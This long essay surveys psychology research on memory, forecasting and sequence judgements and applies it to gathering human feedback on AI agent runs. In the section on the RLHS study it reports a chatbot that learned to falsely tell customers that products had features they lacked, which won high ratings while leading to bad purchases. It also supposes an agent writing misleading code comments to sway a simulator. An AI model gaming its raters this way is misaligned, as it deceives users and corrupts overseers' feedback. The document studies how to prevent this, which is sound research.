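Some experiments find separate roles for the average, the peak and the end. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people worked on a demanding mental task and later recalled how much effort and discomfort it had involved. Each of the three ratings explained something about these recollections that the other two did not, while the total explained nothing. Across this research, people don't judge a sequence by adding up its moments. How much extra weight they give to peaks and endings varies between settings, and is often modest once the average is accounted for.

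### When the last moment counts as an ending

In an earlier experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, people talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. Some expected the contact to end that day, and others expected to meet again. People's feelings during the last conversation closely matched how they judged the whole relationship if they thought it was over, but not at all if they expected to meet again. Both groups had just finished the same last half-hour, so recency alone can't explain the difference.

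A study of a simulated queue had a similar result. People who joined an unusually short queue felt hopeful, and stayed hopeful for some time even when it moved slowly. Once they stopped expecting a short wait, their mood dropped sharply. Their overall judgement reflected only that disappointment, perhaps because their earlier hope had turned out to be false.

Later experiments also reproduced the usual end effect but found no tendency to overweight final moments simply because they come last. They traced the effect to other processes. A last moment may count because it shows people how things turned out, or because they regard the episode as complete. If the booking agent's final test passes, a rater has good reason to let that change the verdict, because the result is evidence about the whole run. A polite closing message in the same position gives the rater much less information.

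### Gifts, whole days and long delays

The peak-end rule has weaker support for pleasant experiences than for painful ones. Earlier research found that people were less pleased with a good gift followed by a lesser one than with the good gift alone. Mah and Bernstein (2019) tried to reproduce this in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97, reported in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*. They found no such pattern and concluded that the rule has little or no effect on judgements of small, simple pleasures.

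Longer and more varied episodes also cause trouble for it. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, review several cases:

- For whole days, Miron-Shatz found in three national samples that the average of people's feelings, weighted by how long they lasted, best predicted the verdict. People largely ignored how the day ended.
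- For holidays of 2 to 16 days, the average over the days was the best predictor, both straight afterwards and a month later.
- For meals, length had little effect, but neither did peaks or endings.
- For complex experiences with many different parts, the subject of *From Experience to Memory*, the average again did better than the peak or the end.

These results are more compatible with the meta-analysis than they seem. Alaybek and colleagues show that peaks and ends correlate strongly with people's overall judgements in most settings, whereas much of this research tests whether they predict those judgements better than the average does, and often they don't.

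People judge a past experience differently after a long delay. Li and colleagues report that Geng and others found that peaks and endings predicted judgements made after short delays, but that the link weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks. After that, people relied more on their general knowledge of that kind of event. For example, someone who judges a skiing trip two months later may mostly be reporting what they think of skiing.

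A small shift of this kind can appear within an hour. In a second experiment, Fredrickson and Kahneman had 96 students watch the same clips and rank them at the end. Some knew in advance that they would rank the clips, and the others had to rely on memory. The two groups ranked the unpleasant clips very similarly (a correlation of .85) but agreed less about the pleasant ones (.58). Those who relied on memory ranked the puppy higher and the waves lower. The researchers suspect that these students judged the idea of each film rather than the experience of watching it, since a puppy with a flower sounds more delightful than waves on a beach. A rater who remembers a run only as "the one that fixed the booking fault" could similarly judge that description rather than the run itself.

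### Keeping a running score or relying on memory

People can judge a sequence as it unfolds, updating a running impression as they go, which psychologists call online evaluation. Fredrickson and Kahneman's advance warning was meant to encourage this. For the unpleasant clips, the correlation between length and ranking was .24 with the warning and .12 without it. This suggests that people who judge along the way take slightly more account of length, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

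Mason and colleagues (2026) studied people trying to judge and remember a sequence at the same time. Participants saw seven two-digit numbers, one every two and a half seconds, and then either bid for the sequence or recalled its numbers. Each sequence was worth the average of its numbers, and the payment rules made an honest estimate the best bid. One group always bid, a second always recalled the numbers, and a third learned which task it faced only after each sequence.

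People who knew they would have to recall the numbers remembered 61% of them, while those who had to be ready for either recall or bidding remembered 50%. Preparing for both did not improve their bids. The researchers calculated that this second group would have earned about 49 credits per sequence instead of 40 if they had concentrated on memorising and bid the average of whatever they recalled.

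In a second experiment with 262 people, one group had to do both tasks after every sequence. This time the bids became less accurate, while the effect on memory was unclear. Most people's bids at least partly followed the average of all the numbers shown, and only a few people seemed to rely on recall alone. People apparently keep a running average even when memorising would pay better.

The order of the questions also matters. In an earlier experiment by Mason, Brown and colleagues (2023), reported in *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, people recalled and bid for every sequence. The average of all the numbers they had seen best predicted their bid if they bid first, but the average of the numbers they remembered was the better predictor if they recalled first. Asking people to recall a sequence before judging it seems to make their judgement depend more on what they remember.

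These experiments differ greatly from watching an agent work. Each sequence took less than twenty seconds, and the researchers inferred the running score from the bids instead of collecting ratings partway through. The experiments also can't show whether people would neglect length, because every sequence had seven numbers and the right answer was an average. But they show that judging along the way takes attention, and that a rater who also has to remember details for later may do one of the two jobs worse.

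### From pain to another's work

A person who rates an agent feels none of what the agent does, so this research may apply only in part. The closest match is an earlier study of colonoscopies lasting from 4 to 69 minutes, in which the doctor and nurse judged each patient's discomfort without seeing the patient's ratings. According to Kahneman and colleagues, their judgements also depended on the worst and final moments and were unrelated to length, so people can judge pain this way without feeling it. The number sequences also support this, because people averaged them although there was nothing to feel.

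Raters of long runs will therefore probably remember selectively, rely more on average quality than on the total, and judge differently after a delay. The exact form of the peak-end rule is only an analogy here, because it comes from intense experiences rated on a single scale. Agent runs are usually long, mixed and unemotional, more like the days and holidays for which the average best predicted overall judgements.

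"Peak" also means something different in an agent's log than in pain research, where it is the highest rating the person gave. Someone has to decide which step in the log was worst, for example whether deleting a customer's file was worse than misreading an instruction, and different raters may pick different steps.

Giving heavy weight to the peak and the ending is not always a mistake. A single destructive action may matter more than fifty sound ones, and the last test result is often the best evidence of whether the work succeeded. The final minute of a colonoscopy, by contrast, doesn't show how painful the earlier minutes were. Length also matters differently in the two cases. More pain is worse, but more steps are worse only if someone cares about time or cost. The log already records both, so a collector who wants length to count can take it from the log instead of relying on raters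 to notice it.

Li and colleagues surveyed 324 patients a few minutes after a medical consultation. Trust in the doctor correlated .861 with ratings of the end of the visit, .839 with ratings of its general course and .830 with ratings of its supposed high points. These similar figures give little reason to think endings matter more than the rest of the visit. The patients answered everything in one sitting, so a good overall impression could have raised all the scores together, as the researchers acknowledge. A form that asks a rater to score the worst step, the last step and the whole run would have the same weakness.

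### When to ask for the verdict

A collector can ask for a verdict after the rater watches the run, take ratings during the run, or let the rater review the record before deciding.

Asking raters to judge a run from memory is quick, and it suits a collector who wants to know how satisfied users will be, since users also judge from memory. For other purposes, it has few advantages besides low cost. The collector should at least tell raters beforehand what they will have to judge, and keep the delay before judging short and equal for all the runs being compared. If one rater answers immediately and another the next morning, part of the difference between their judgements may come from the delay.

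Ratings during the run suit someone who wants the sum of the moments, but only if the collector uses them. In the film experiment, students who had just rated every second of a clip still gave overall verdicts that took little account of length. Live rating doesn't correct this neglect, but it doesn't seem to cause it either, because 24 of 37 people still chose the longer cold-water trial when Kahneman and colleagues repeated that experiment without live rating. A collector who gathers step ratings and then trains on a final overall score discards the detail in the step ratings.

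Rating a run live also distracts raters from following it, and live ratings miss anything that becomes clear only later. When the booking agent breaks two features, a live rater can mark the damage without knowing whether the agent will repair it.

Letting raters consult the record while they reach a verdict is the best choice for judging decisions, or how the parts of a run fit together. Raters can reread step 12 in light of step 90, and don't have to remember details while forming an opinion. For judgements of feelings, Fredrickson and Kahneman similarly recommend concrete cues tied to particular times, which help people relive an episode before they judge it. They also suspect that drawing attention to time would reduce duration neglect. For an agent's run, the equivalent would be a timeline with elapsed times and links to the steps.

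Raters with the record open don't need to remember it, but they still decide where to look, and people have neglected length even with every number in front of them. One remedy is to have raters mark important steps as they read, then revisit those steps before giving a verdict, along with a few that the collector has picked from the stretches they skipped. The result with recalled numbers suggests that if raters first list the steps they happen to remember, their verdict may follow that list, so they should make the list from the record.

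## Judging consequences that have not happened yet

The record of an agent's run ends when the agent stops, but the effects of its work continue. After the booking agent submits its repair, the system still has to handle next month's reservations. A rater who wants to count those effects has to predict them, and often how much they will please or annoy people. Psychologists call predictions about future feelings affective forecasts, and study them by asking people how an event will make them feel, then comparing the answers with what people report afterwards.

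The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists four parts of a prediction about future feelings: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, but they tend to overestimate the feeling's strength and duration. This tendency is called the impact bias.

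### How long a setback hurts

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas to predict how happy they would be in the ten years after a decision on tenure, a permanent academic post. The researchers compared these predictions with the happiness reported by 67 people who had already received their decision. Both groups used a scale from 1 to 7.

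| Outcome and time since the decision | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| No tenure, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| No tenure, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

For the first five years, people predicted a gap of about 2.5 points between success and failure, but the reported gap was about half a point. However, only seven people in the sample had recently failed to get tenure. People who care less about tenure may also be less likely to earn it, so those seven may have minded failing less than the people making the predictions would have.

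An election study avoided this problem by following the same people over time. The researchers questioned 57 voters as they left a polling station in Texas in 1994, and reached 25 of them again a month later. Supporters of the losing candidate for governor had expected their happiness to fall from 5.00 to 4.07, but it was 5.33. Supporters of the winner made a smaller error.

In these two studies and a third on romantic relationships, the overestimate was substantial for bad events (an effect size of about .4, measured as a correlation) and small for good ones (.02 to .12). Later studies found overestimates for good events too.

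### One event and everything else

One cause of the impact bias is focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define as overestimating how much we will think about an event and underestimating how much other events will affect our thoughts and feelings.

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, asked 1,993 students at two Midwestern and two Californian universities to rate life satisfaction on a scale from −5 to +5. Some rated their own lives, while others rated the life of a student with similar values and interests at another of the universities.

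Students in California and the Midwest rated their own lives only 0.01 points apart, after adjustment for differences in the make-up of the student bodies. But Midwesterners predicted a gap of 0.57 in California's favour, and Californians predicted one of 0.64. The students were right that Californians were happier with their weather, since satisfaction with winter weather alone differed by about four points, but they gave weather too much weight in life as a whole. Each participant rated only one person, so the error arose even without a side-by-side comparison, which can exaggerate differences further.

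If people overlook the rest of life, reminding them of it should help. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues tested this in *Focalism* (2000) with football fans at the University of Virginia. About two months before a game, 27 students predicted how happy they would be on the days after a win or a loss. Some first filled in a "diary" of a coming day, estimating how long they would spend on classes, friends, meals and other activities.

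Virginia won. Students who had not filled in the diary had predicted that a win would leave them 1.43 points above their usual happiness the next day, on a nine-point scale, but they were 0.14 points below it. Those who had filled it in had predicted a rise of 0.08 points and ended up 0.54 points below. The diary reduced the average error from about 1.6 points to 0.6, but with so few students the reduction was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = .10).

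A larger experiment with 88 fans also found that the diary made predictions more moderate. In another experiment, students listed what they had been thinking about on the Monday or Tuesday after a game, and only 3 of 283 answers mentioned football. The more moderate predictions therefore seem more accurate. But the diary might lower every forecast, which would make predictions less accurate for events that do change people's lives.

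Raters could similarly be reminded to think about what else will happen to the booking system in the coming month, such as routine tests, other repairs and staff checking complaints. Otherwise, a rater who has just read about a broken feature, especially in a vivid description, may imagine it going unnoticed for weeks.

### Overlooking adaptation

Other events can distract people from a setback, but people also make peace with it. They find excuses, revise their opinions or decide they never wanted what they failed to get. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the "psychological immune system" and argue that people fail to allow for it when they predict how they will feel.

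Before the election, supporters of the losing candidate rated George Bush, the eventual winner, 2.93 out of 7 as a future governor. They expected to give him the same rating a month after the election if he won, but their rating rose to 3.60 before he had even taken office.

A laboratory experiment tested the idea more directly. Women applied for a paid job trying out products, and all were rejected. Half believed that one business student would decide, using questions of doubtful relevance. The other half believed that three students would decide independently, using relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three agreed. A rejection by the single student should be easier to dismiss as unfair.

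Before hearing the result, 39 of the women predicted that a rejection would lower their happiness by about two points on a ten-point scale, both immediately and ten minutes later, whichever procedure they faced. The actual drop was 0.4 to 0.7 points at first. Ten minutes later, those with the unfair procedure were back to their starting level, while those with the fair one were 1.26 points below theirs. The broader statistical test was inconclusive (p = .18), so the evidence for this pattern comes from comparisons the researchers had planned in advance.

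A rater might similarly predict that users will resent a clumsy new booking screen for months, when most will get used to it in a week. The rater should allow for this if the collector wants to know about later satisfaction, but not if the collector wants to know how much work the screen creates, since users may stop complaining while still losing time.

### Does the question create the error?

In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) challenged the evidence that people overestimate how intense their future feelings will be. Many of these studies ask people to predict how happy they will be in general after some event. Levine and colleagues argued that people may instead predict how they will feel about the event itself. A voter who expects to be miserable about an election result may be right about that, and still seem wrong when a researcher phones a month later and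 asks how happy they are without mentioning the election.

Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. They argued that forecasters who fail to realise they will be thinking about other things are making a real error about the future, however the question is worded. They also designed the job experiment to measure feelings within minutes of the rejection, when nobody could have forgotten it, and people still overestimated their disappointment. This counters the claim that people had merely forgotten the event. It is weaker evidence against the claim about misreading, since the women could still have taken a question about their happiness as one about the rejection.

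In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis left out many contrary studies, classified studies badly, miscoded some, and merged conditions that researchers had designed to produce opposite effects. With studies excluded or recoded as they recommended, the meta-analysis still showed its main pattern, that people forecast more accurately when asked how they will feel about the event, or how they will feel immediately after it, than when asked how they will feel in general after a delay. Later studies of elections, exam grades and lost money have measured the strength of an emotion separately from its frequency and from general mood, and found that people forecast some of these more accurately than others.

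The two sides disagree more about why forecasts of general happiness go wrong than about whether they do. For trajectory feedback, it is safer to ask raters about a specific effect at a specific time. A rater can probably judge a customer's annoyance at finding a double booking more accurately than the effect of the agent's work on the customer's satisfaction over a year.

These experiments are about people's own feelings, or the feelings of people much like them. Raters of agents must often predict facts first, such as whether a repair will hold, and errors in those predictions need a different remedy from errors about feelings.

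### Guessing the rest of a run

If a segment stops before the task is finished, the rater's guess about what comes next can decide which segment wins. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a preference model that includes this guess. It scores each segment by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = Σ r + V(end)

In the bootstrapped return, Σ r is the reward collected during the segment, and V(end) is the rater's estimate of the reward still to come, which can be wrong. The change in expected return, defined earlier, also depends on reward after the segment, but it uses the total that an ideal agent would collect.

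A version of their example with invented numbers shows the effect. A robot stands in cell 1 of a corridor whose cells are numbered 0 to 6 from left to right. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the treasure in cell 6. In segment A, the robot moves one cell left, and in segment B, it moves two cells right. Both clips stop there. One rater knows that the corridor has a wall at each end. Another wrongly believes that a robot leaving cell 0 on the left reappears in cell 6.

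| How the rater scores segments | A | B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return only | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Bootstrapped return, knows about the walls | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 12% |
| Bootstrapped return, mistaken about the walls | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 95% |

Both raters want the robot to reach the treasure quickly, but they usually make opposite choices. A developer who assumes partial return would conclude from the mistaken rater's choices that moving left is valuable in itself, and the trained robot might walk into the wall.

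Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by fitting r and V as separate quantities. Every step in a segment contributes to r, but only the final position contributes to V. Over many comparisons, the same cell appears in the middle of some segments and at the end of others, which makes it possible to estimate r and V separately. The developer then trains the agent on r, the rater's goal, and discards V, the rater's beliefs about how to reach it. The same separation would help with chess, where people favour positions in which they have captured the queen. The agent should learn that they want to win, and that capturing the queen is only a means to that end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice.

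The test of this method used simulated people. Two of them wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but one thought the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered the shared goal from either one's choices, with a typical error of 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to do this, even on this small grid.

Learning was faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same place, because the two estimates of the future were equal and cancelled out. People collecting feedback on agents can similarly compare stretches of work that leave the system in the same condition. Two agents rarely produce identical code, so the estimates would usually cancel only approximately.

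The method depends on how people choose. In the delivery-game experiment described earlier, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people judge by regret and have mistaken beliefs about the world, none of the three formulas they compare (partial return, regret and bootstrapped return) reliably recovers what people want. Their main theorem also assumes that raters expect the effects of any segment to fade eventually, which fits poorly when an agent deletes a company's only backup. They offer a way to loosen the theorem's conditions by adding fictitious states to the model, but a rater who misjudges irreversible damage still gives the developer bad information about it.

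### Showing raters what happened next

Raters still have to guess the consequences even when their guesses are modelled. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, instead simulate the consequences and show them to raters before asking for a judgement. They were worried about honest mistakes, but also that when a rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, an AI system can earn a higher rating by raising expectations without improving the result.

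Their main test involved a shopping chatbot. A customer needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A purchase scores −1 if it lacks the required feature. Otherwise its score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1. Buying nothing scores 0.

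The researchers trained chatbots on comparisons between two stores' conversations. In one version, the judge chose right after the conversations and the decision to buy. In the other, the judge first learned whether the purchased product met the requirement. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and supplied the judgements, so no human ratings went into the training.

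With immediate judgements, one chatbot's average satisfaction rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average value of the purchases fell to −0.71. It had learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41, but the purchases had a value of 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways in ten shopping scenarios. The participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

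| Result | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Regret here means choosing to return the product and is unrelated to the regret formula. The first row matters most for anyone who collects feedback, because people rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, although one regularly led users into bad purchases.

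The evidence for the trained chatbots is more direct than the evidence for human judgement after hindsight, because people only tested the results of the training. In a separate check, the language model's preferred store matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios. That is reassuring for simple shopping decisions, but ten scenarios are too few to show that a model could replace experts who judge complicated work.

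### How far to trust the simulation

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can remove the incentive to deceive, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. They can keep the conversation out of the simulator because the outcome depends only on which product the customer buys. In one check, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot model, which is much smaller and predicted outcomes less accurately. The value of purchases fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate judgements.

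An agent's work is harder to keep separate from the simulator, because the simulator has to examine a software repair to predict whether it will hold. If the agent writes a confident comment in the code claiming that the change handles every case, the comment could mislead the simulator just as a confident message misleads a rater. Simulator errors that the agent can't influence also do damage. For example, if the simulator never predicts slow failures, raters won't penalise agents for causing them.

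The simulation also has to run for long enough. Suppose later rewards count for less by a factor γ at each step, and the rater sees N steps of consequences. Liang and colleagues prove that the unseen remainder can change the difference in value between two options by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, showing 50 steps leaves an error of at most about 0.05. If γ is 0.99, the maximum error is about 60, which is too large to be very useful. The formula covers only what happens after the simulation stops and assumes that the simulated steps are correct.

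Even an accurate description of an outcome can leave out the alternatives. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer got what they asked for and had no reason to complain, because the simulation showed only the product they bought. Raters who see how one agent's repair turned out may not realise that a simpler repair would have worked as well.

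Hindsight removes some of the need to predict facts, but a rater who reads about a simulated outcome still has to imagine living with it. People in the shopping study learned that a television lacked 8K resolution but did not spend a year watching it, so focalism and neglected adaptation could still affect their ratings.

Showing raters the outcome helps when the collector wants to judge results. But if the collector wants to judge the quality of the agent's decisions, a single lucky outcome can make a reckless choice look wise. In that case, raters should either judge the decisions before seeing the outcome or see several possible outcomes with their probabilities.

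For software, a collector can often replace much of the guesswork with a trial. Running the repaired booking system on a copy of last month's reservations would reveal many faults that a language model might fail to predict. Some consequences will appear only in real use. For those, the collector can recheck a sample of runs a month later to see how often the earlier judgements were wrong.

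## Cutting a sequence into parts and ordering them

Few raters can read a whole run, so whoever collects the feedback has to decide where to cut the record and what the rater sees first. These decisions can change a verdict even if the rater eventually sees every step. They involve the order of good and bad moments within a sequence, how much of the run each verdict covers, and the order in which the rater sees evidence or competing runs.

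### Saving the best dinner for last

*Negative Time Preference* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1991) used questions about free restaurant dinners to challenge economists' usual assumption that people value a good thing more the sooner they get it. Loewenstein and Prelec gave a fuller account in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993). Of the 95 Harvard students they asked, 82 preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of these 82, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, one in each month, 57% put the French dinner second. At least 37% must have given both answers, since the two shares add up to 137%.

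No weighted sum can produce both answers. Suppose a schedule is worth w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ measure how good each month's dinner is, and w₁ and w₂ how much each month counts. Someone who wants the French dinner sooner must have w₁ > w₂. Someone who puts it after the Greek dinner must have

w₁u(Greek) + w₂u(French) > w₁u(French) + w₂u(Greek)

which simplifies to w₂ > w₁, because the French dinner is the better one.

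The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. Most people eat at home most nights, so mentioning it hardly changed the options and mainly reminded people that they were choosing a sequence.

Another question directly tested separability, the condition that whatever two sequences share should not affect which is better. Thirty-seven Yale students chose between the first two schedules below, then between the last two.

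| Weekend 1 | Weekend 2 | Weekend 3 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Home | Home | 16% |
| Home | French | Home | 84% |
| French | Home | Lobster | 54% |
| Home | French | Lobster | 46% |

In each choice, the students decided only when to have the French dinner, because the third weekend was the same in both options. Yet at least 38% of them must have switched when a lobster dinner replaced the third weekend at home. Loewenstein and Prelec think people want to spread good things out, and with lobster on the third weekend, an early French dinner puts more time between the two. The result was similar with 51 museum visitors and two extra weekends at home, so the switch doesn't depend on the dinners being in adjacent weeks.

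People don't treat every pair of events as a sequence. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and one with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% put the aunt first, but only 52% did when the weekends were 26 weeks apart. People seem to want a good ending only when the events are close together and belong to one plan, as the steps of an agent's run do.

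### Measuring improvement and spread

Loewenstein and Prelec turned these two wishes into a formula. It compares the running total of a sequence with what the running total would be if the same amount of good were shared out evenly. For period t of n:

dₜ = (t/n) × (total for all periods) − (total for periods 1 to t)

A positive d means that better things are still to come, and a negative d means that the best is over. The value of the sequence is then

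V = Σu + βΣd + σΣ|d|

The number β is positive for someone who likes improvement, and σ is negative for someone who likes good things spread evenly. If both are zero, only the sum counts.

An evening at home scores 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster 2. The schedule 1, 0, 0 has running totals of 1, 1, 1. Spreading the same total evenly over the three evenings would give running totals of ⅓, ⅔, 1. Subtracting the first set from the second gives −⅔, −⅓ and 0. These differences sum to −1, and their absolute values sum to 1.

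| Schedule | Improvement | Unevenness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 − β + σ |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 + 0.67σ |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 + β + σ |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2β + 2σ |

Anyone with a positive β and a negative σ prefers the second schedule to the first. They prefer the third to the fourth only if −σ is greater than β, meaning that the wish for spread outweighs the wish for improvement.

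To estimate β and σ, the researchers had 52 museum visitors rate all 30 possible orders of one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones. β was positive for 77% of the visitors and averaged 0.28, while σ was negative for 67% and averaged −0.13. With these averages, the formula predicts that people will save the French dinner for the second weekend whether or not lobster follows, so it explains the students' switch only for people who care more than average about spread.

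The formula still predicted people's ratings better than a discounting formula did, with an average correlation of .60 compared with .38. The discounting formula reached .38 only when it was allowed to count later weekends for more than earlier ones, and in its best fit each weekend counted for about 23% more than the one before. When the researchers ruled this out, the correlation fell to .08. Developers who train an agent on discounted reward assume the opposite, that later outcomes count for less.

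People's favourite order was 1, 0, 1, 0, 2, which they rated 7.3 out of 10 on average. The steadily rising 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 averaged 6.1, and the steadily falling 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 came last with 3.3. The formula underrated the favourite by more than a point and overrated orders with two boring weekends in a row. In a second study, 57 people rated matched sets of sequences that differed in a single weekend. Changing that weekend shifted a sequence's rank in the direction the formula predicts in 29 of 36 comparisons.

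Some reasons for liking improvement don't apply to someone who grades an agent. Loewenstein and Prelec mention the pleasure of looking forward to a treat and the relief of getting something unpleasant over with, and a rater feels neither about step 40 of a software repair. But they also suggest that people judge changes instead of levels and dislike a fall more than they like an equal rise, which could affect anyone who watches a count of passing tests go up and down. We can reasonably expect raters to favour runs that get better, but we can't tell from these studies how strong the preference would be. The studies asked people to plan pleasant events in their own lives, such as weekends, and the preference can disappear when people answer in another form.

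A collector should keep the steps of a single run in their original order, because they depend on one another. Random order is useful only when the original order carries no meaning. If an agent answers ten unrelated customer emails, each rater can see them in a different random order, which stops a lucky sequence from helping one agent.

Recording progress at each step, such as the number of passing tests, is also useful because it lets the collector find pairs of runs that made similar mistakes and reached the same result, one by recovering and the other by slipping back after early progress. Whether raters are wrong to favour the recovery depends on what the collector wants the ratings to measure.

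### Breaks weaken the trend

Software for viewing agent runs usually divides them into stages, pages or collapsible sections. *On the Making of an Experience* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2000) examines how such breaks affect people's judgements. It suggests that once part of an experience ends, people remember their overall judgement of it but not its pattern, and that they judge the whole by averaging their judgements of the parts.

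They illustrate this with a play whose rating rises from 4 to 9 over six equal stretches. Suppose a viewer scores anything continuous halfway between its average rating and its final rating. Without breaks, the play averages 6.5 and ends on 9, so it scores 7.75. If it is split into three acts rated {4, 5}, {6, 7} and {8, 9}, the acts score 4.75, 6.75 and 8.75, and the play scores their average, 6.75.

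| How the viewer divides the play | Improving | Worsening | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 7.75 | 5.25 | 2.5 |
| Three acts | 6.75 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| Six separate parts | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

In the first experiment, 54 students listened to an annoying noise that changed in loudness. They heard four patterns with the same total loudness: rising, falling, falling then rising, and rising then falling. Each pattern had a continuous version and a version divided into five parts by five-second silences. After listening to each version, the students rated how annoying it was overall, from 0 to 100.

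Continuous patterns that ended by getting louder scored 81.5, and those that ended by getting quieter scored 51.3. When silences broke up the patterns, the scores were 74.3 and 58.8, so the gap shrank from about 30 points to about 15.

Silences also give the ears a rest, so they might affect annoyance in other ways. A second experiment avoided this problem by showing 120 students bars that represented the value of a stock portfolio. The students said how satisfied they were with its performance. For some, the bars moved smoothly, while for others they moved in five distinct steps over the same length of time. Trend again had less effect on their satisfaction when the bars moved in steps.

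Live ratings had a similar effect. In the noise experiment, the gap was about 28 points for students who gave only a final verdict, and about 18 for those who also rated their annoyance throughout. Ariely and Zauberman suspect that people who rate as they go divide up the experience themselves. Adding step ratings to a form will therefore probably change the final verdicts too.

*Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003) reports four more experiments in which more breaks led people to weight the parts of an experience more equally. The position of the breaks also mattered.

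Two agent runs therefore need the same kind of divisions before anyone compares them. Suppose both runs get steadily worse, but the viewer splits one into five stages and shows the other unbroken. The breaks hide some of the first run's decline, so raters may prefer it for that reason alone. Whoever collects the feedback should use one rule for placing breaks, preferably at the ends of subtasks, and record where they fell.

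### One case at a time or many together

Breaks can also affect decisions about several separate events. In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) distinguish narrow bracketing, where a person makes each choice in isolation, from broad bracketing, where the person considers the consequences of all the choices together.

Considering gambles together rather than one at a time can change whether a person accepts them. Suppose someone counts a loss two and a half times as much as an equal gain, and is offered a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Its value to them is ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so they refuse it. Two of these gambles taken together have a one in four chance of winning $400, an even chance of winning $100 and a one in four chance of losing $200. The pair's value is 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so the same person accepts the pair, though they would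 refuse both gambles if they considered them one at a time.

*On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (Redelmeier and Tversky, 1992) found that people sometimes reject a single play of a gamble but accept repeated plays. People also tended to judge a gamble in isolation when the researchers singled it out from a larger set. Physicians made different choices when they considered problems case by case than when they considered them from a broader perspective.

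The frequency of feedback can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (Thaler, Tversky and colleagues, 1997), participants divided money between a riskier fund and a safer one. Those who got feedback most often had the most information, but took the least risk and earned the least.

Experiments of this kind often change both how many decisions people see together and whether they see separate results or a total. *Bracketing effects on risk tolerance* (Moher and Koehler, 2010) varied the two independently. In one study, 80 students decided how much of 100 cents to invest in each of twelve identical gambles. Students who saw the gambles in groups of three invested more than those who saw them one at a time. Adding up the results for every three gambles made no difference.

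When another 84 students saw gambles whose chances of winning varied between 30% and 37%, seeing three at once no longer raised investment overall. Among those who saw three at once, students who also got a total invested less. The grouping effect also did not appear when students had to choose between a gamble and a sure gain. These results are a reason for caution with agents, whose tasks are rarely identical.

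The arithmetic of separate judgements still applies. Suppose an agent skips a slow check. This saves two minutes in nine runs out of ten and loses ten minutes in the tenth, when the agent has to redo its work. Over ten runs, the habit saves 18 − 10 = 8 minutes. If a rater judges each run alone and gives lost minutes two and a half times the weight of saved ones, the scores add up to 18 − 25 = −7, and the developer trains the agent to stop skipping the check.

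Showing ten runs on one screen would make the benefit visible, but raters could overlook a rare disaster, such as a run that deletes a customer's records, or average out its harm. Judging runs together suits small, reversible harms, while severe mistakes need individual review. In either case, the collector should fix the number of runs per judgement and draw them at random from all attempts at that kind of task. The collector should also record, with each label, how many runs the rater saw and whether totals were shown.

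### Clips or whole runs

The size of the unit also determines how much a developer can learn about individual steps. Comparing two whole runs of 100 steps each produces one label for 200 steps. Cutting each run into ten clips and comparing the clips in pairs takes the same amount of reading but produces ten labels, each covering only 20 steps.

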